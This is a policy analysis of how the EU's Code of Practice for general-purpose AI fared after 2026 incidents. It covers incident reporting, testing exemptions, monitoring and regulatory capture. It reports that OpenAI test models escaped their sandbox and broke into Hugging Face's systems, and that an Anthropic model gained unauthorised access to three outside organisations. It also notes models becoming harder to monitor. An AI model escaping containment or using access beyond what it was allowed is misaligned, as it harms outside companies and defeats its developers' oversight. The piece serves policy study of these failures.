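### What signatories have reported

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes a new "Frontier Governance Framework" explaining how the company's practices fit the Code. The new framework builds on the safety framework that OpenAI has had since 2023. The document also mentions testing before release, published reports on major models and the use of outside experts. OpenAI was already doing these things before the Code, so its own account is weak evidence that signing changed its behaviour.

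The account also leaves out the most relevant event. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The account's cybersecurity section is mostly about giving defenders access to capable models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several companies' safety frameworks with the Code's measures, including the rule that a company may proceed only if risks are acceptable. The comparison can show gaps in the documents, but not whether companies follow them. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks it used also predated the final Code.

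The Commission appears not to have published an assessment of any signatory's compliance, and the Code doesn't require signatories to publish their yearly self-assessments. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on incidents that become public.

### The 2026 break-ins

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

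Anthropic then disclosed that one of its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In a later assessment, the company attributed this to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

During drafting, Hugging Face called loss of control speculative and wanted it off the mandatory list. The attack was much less serious than the catastrophes safety researchers fear, but models acted outside their developer's control and attacked a real company. This is a strong argument for having kept both loss of control and cyber offence on the list.

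### Do the rules cover models in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, disagrees in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. It points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents.

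The alliance's argument is convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't cover an unreleased model acting alone. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition very well, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether to update the Act to cover models in testing.

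Article 55 suggests otherwise, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Code accordingly requires companies to determine that the risks are acceptable before they continue developing a model. These words would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The most sensible reading may be that a company has these duties while preparing a model for the market, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the point.

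### Which provisions worked?

The duty to report incidents seems to have worked at least partly. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) says that both companies informed EU officials, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI did so under the AI Act. Outsiders can't tell whether the reports met the Code's deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved.

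The reports did not give the AI Office everything it needed. It found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Complete incident reports should have answered at least the first two.

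The drafters weakened the duty to report near misses, which left the AI Office with less information. If models had tried and failed to leave their sandboxes before, the office could have seen a pattern under the first draft, but under the final text it may have to work out what to ask to learn of those attempts.

OpenAI paused development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, then tightened security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The Code requires similar steps when risks are not acceptable. But the pause came only after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have had reasons other than the Code, such as its reputation or possible lawsuits.

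The incidents happened during internal testing, where the drafters had weakened the checks. OpenAI might not have predicted the escape by looking ahead during training, as the third draft required, but it would have had to ask whether its safeguards were ready for a more capable model.

The Code's requirement for outside testing could not have prevented the attack either, because the testing is required only by the time a model goes on the market. The security rules do require isolated environments, but mainly to stop a model from copying out its own weights, and a model can attack another company without doing that.

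Monitoring may be the hardest part to fix. Küsters argues that the technical details show that many instances of the models shared ways to break in, rather than one agent going rogue. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan in a single run, but a company has to notice that run among millions. The Commission has asked both companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Signatories already have to tell the AI Office about such changes in their Model Reports, so those reports may not be detailed enough to be useful.

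The public learned of the first attack because Hugging Face detected it. The Digital SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible.

### Are companies now helping to run the regulation?

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of regulation. They compared the Code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, coding each text for matters such as the risks it identifies, the future it presents as desirable and who it treats as a legitimate regulator. They conclude that the Code gives companies part of the responsibility for controlling the risks they create. Regulators depend on the expertise and infrastructure of the companies they have to control, and companies can use that dependence to shape the rules.

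The Code's structure partly supports this view. Signatories judge their own risks, and they discuss the meaning of the text with the AI Office in a taskforce that excludes their critics. But the article analyses three documents, which can show how responsibility is distributed but not who prevails when a company and the regulator disagree. It also describes the Code as "co-produced with industry", which understates the role of the independent chairs who wrote it.

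The main argument against the co-stewardship view is that the Commission keeps the power to assess and enforce. A company can decide that its risks are acceptable, but the AI Office can reject its reasoning, evaluate the model and ultimately restrict it or fine the company. The office has already not accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures as enough, and the companies had to answer further questions.

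These powers are less useful if the office can't check the answers. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers noted in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or order under these rules.

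Political pressure could also discourage the Commission from using its powers. When it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might react the same way to enforcement of the AI Act. For now, the companies also control most of the information that enforcement depends on.

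### Revising the Code

The AI Office's first regular review of the Code is due by summer 2027. No revision appears to be publicly under way. In the meantime, the office can issue guidance on unclear terms, which would be quicker than changing the text.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will share any updated text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. It includes no similar commitment to civil society groups or researchers, and it doesn't say whether independent chairs would write the new version. The office may also propose a streamlined process, which could mean fewer rounds of comments. Article 56 of the AI Act still allows civil society and academics to support the drafting of codes, so the office could invite them again.

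Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a stricter version would need new signatures. The companies would have much the same leverage as in 2025, except that the AI Office can now investigate and fine a company whether or not it signs. The incidents also exposed specific gaps for the office to close, such as the weak checks on models before release. Closing some of these gaps may require amending the Act, because the Code can't go beyond it. The European Parliament would then have a vote, which it didn't have on the Code.
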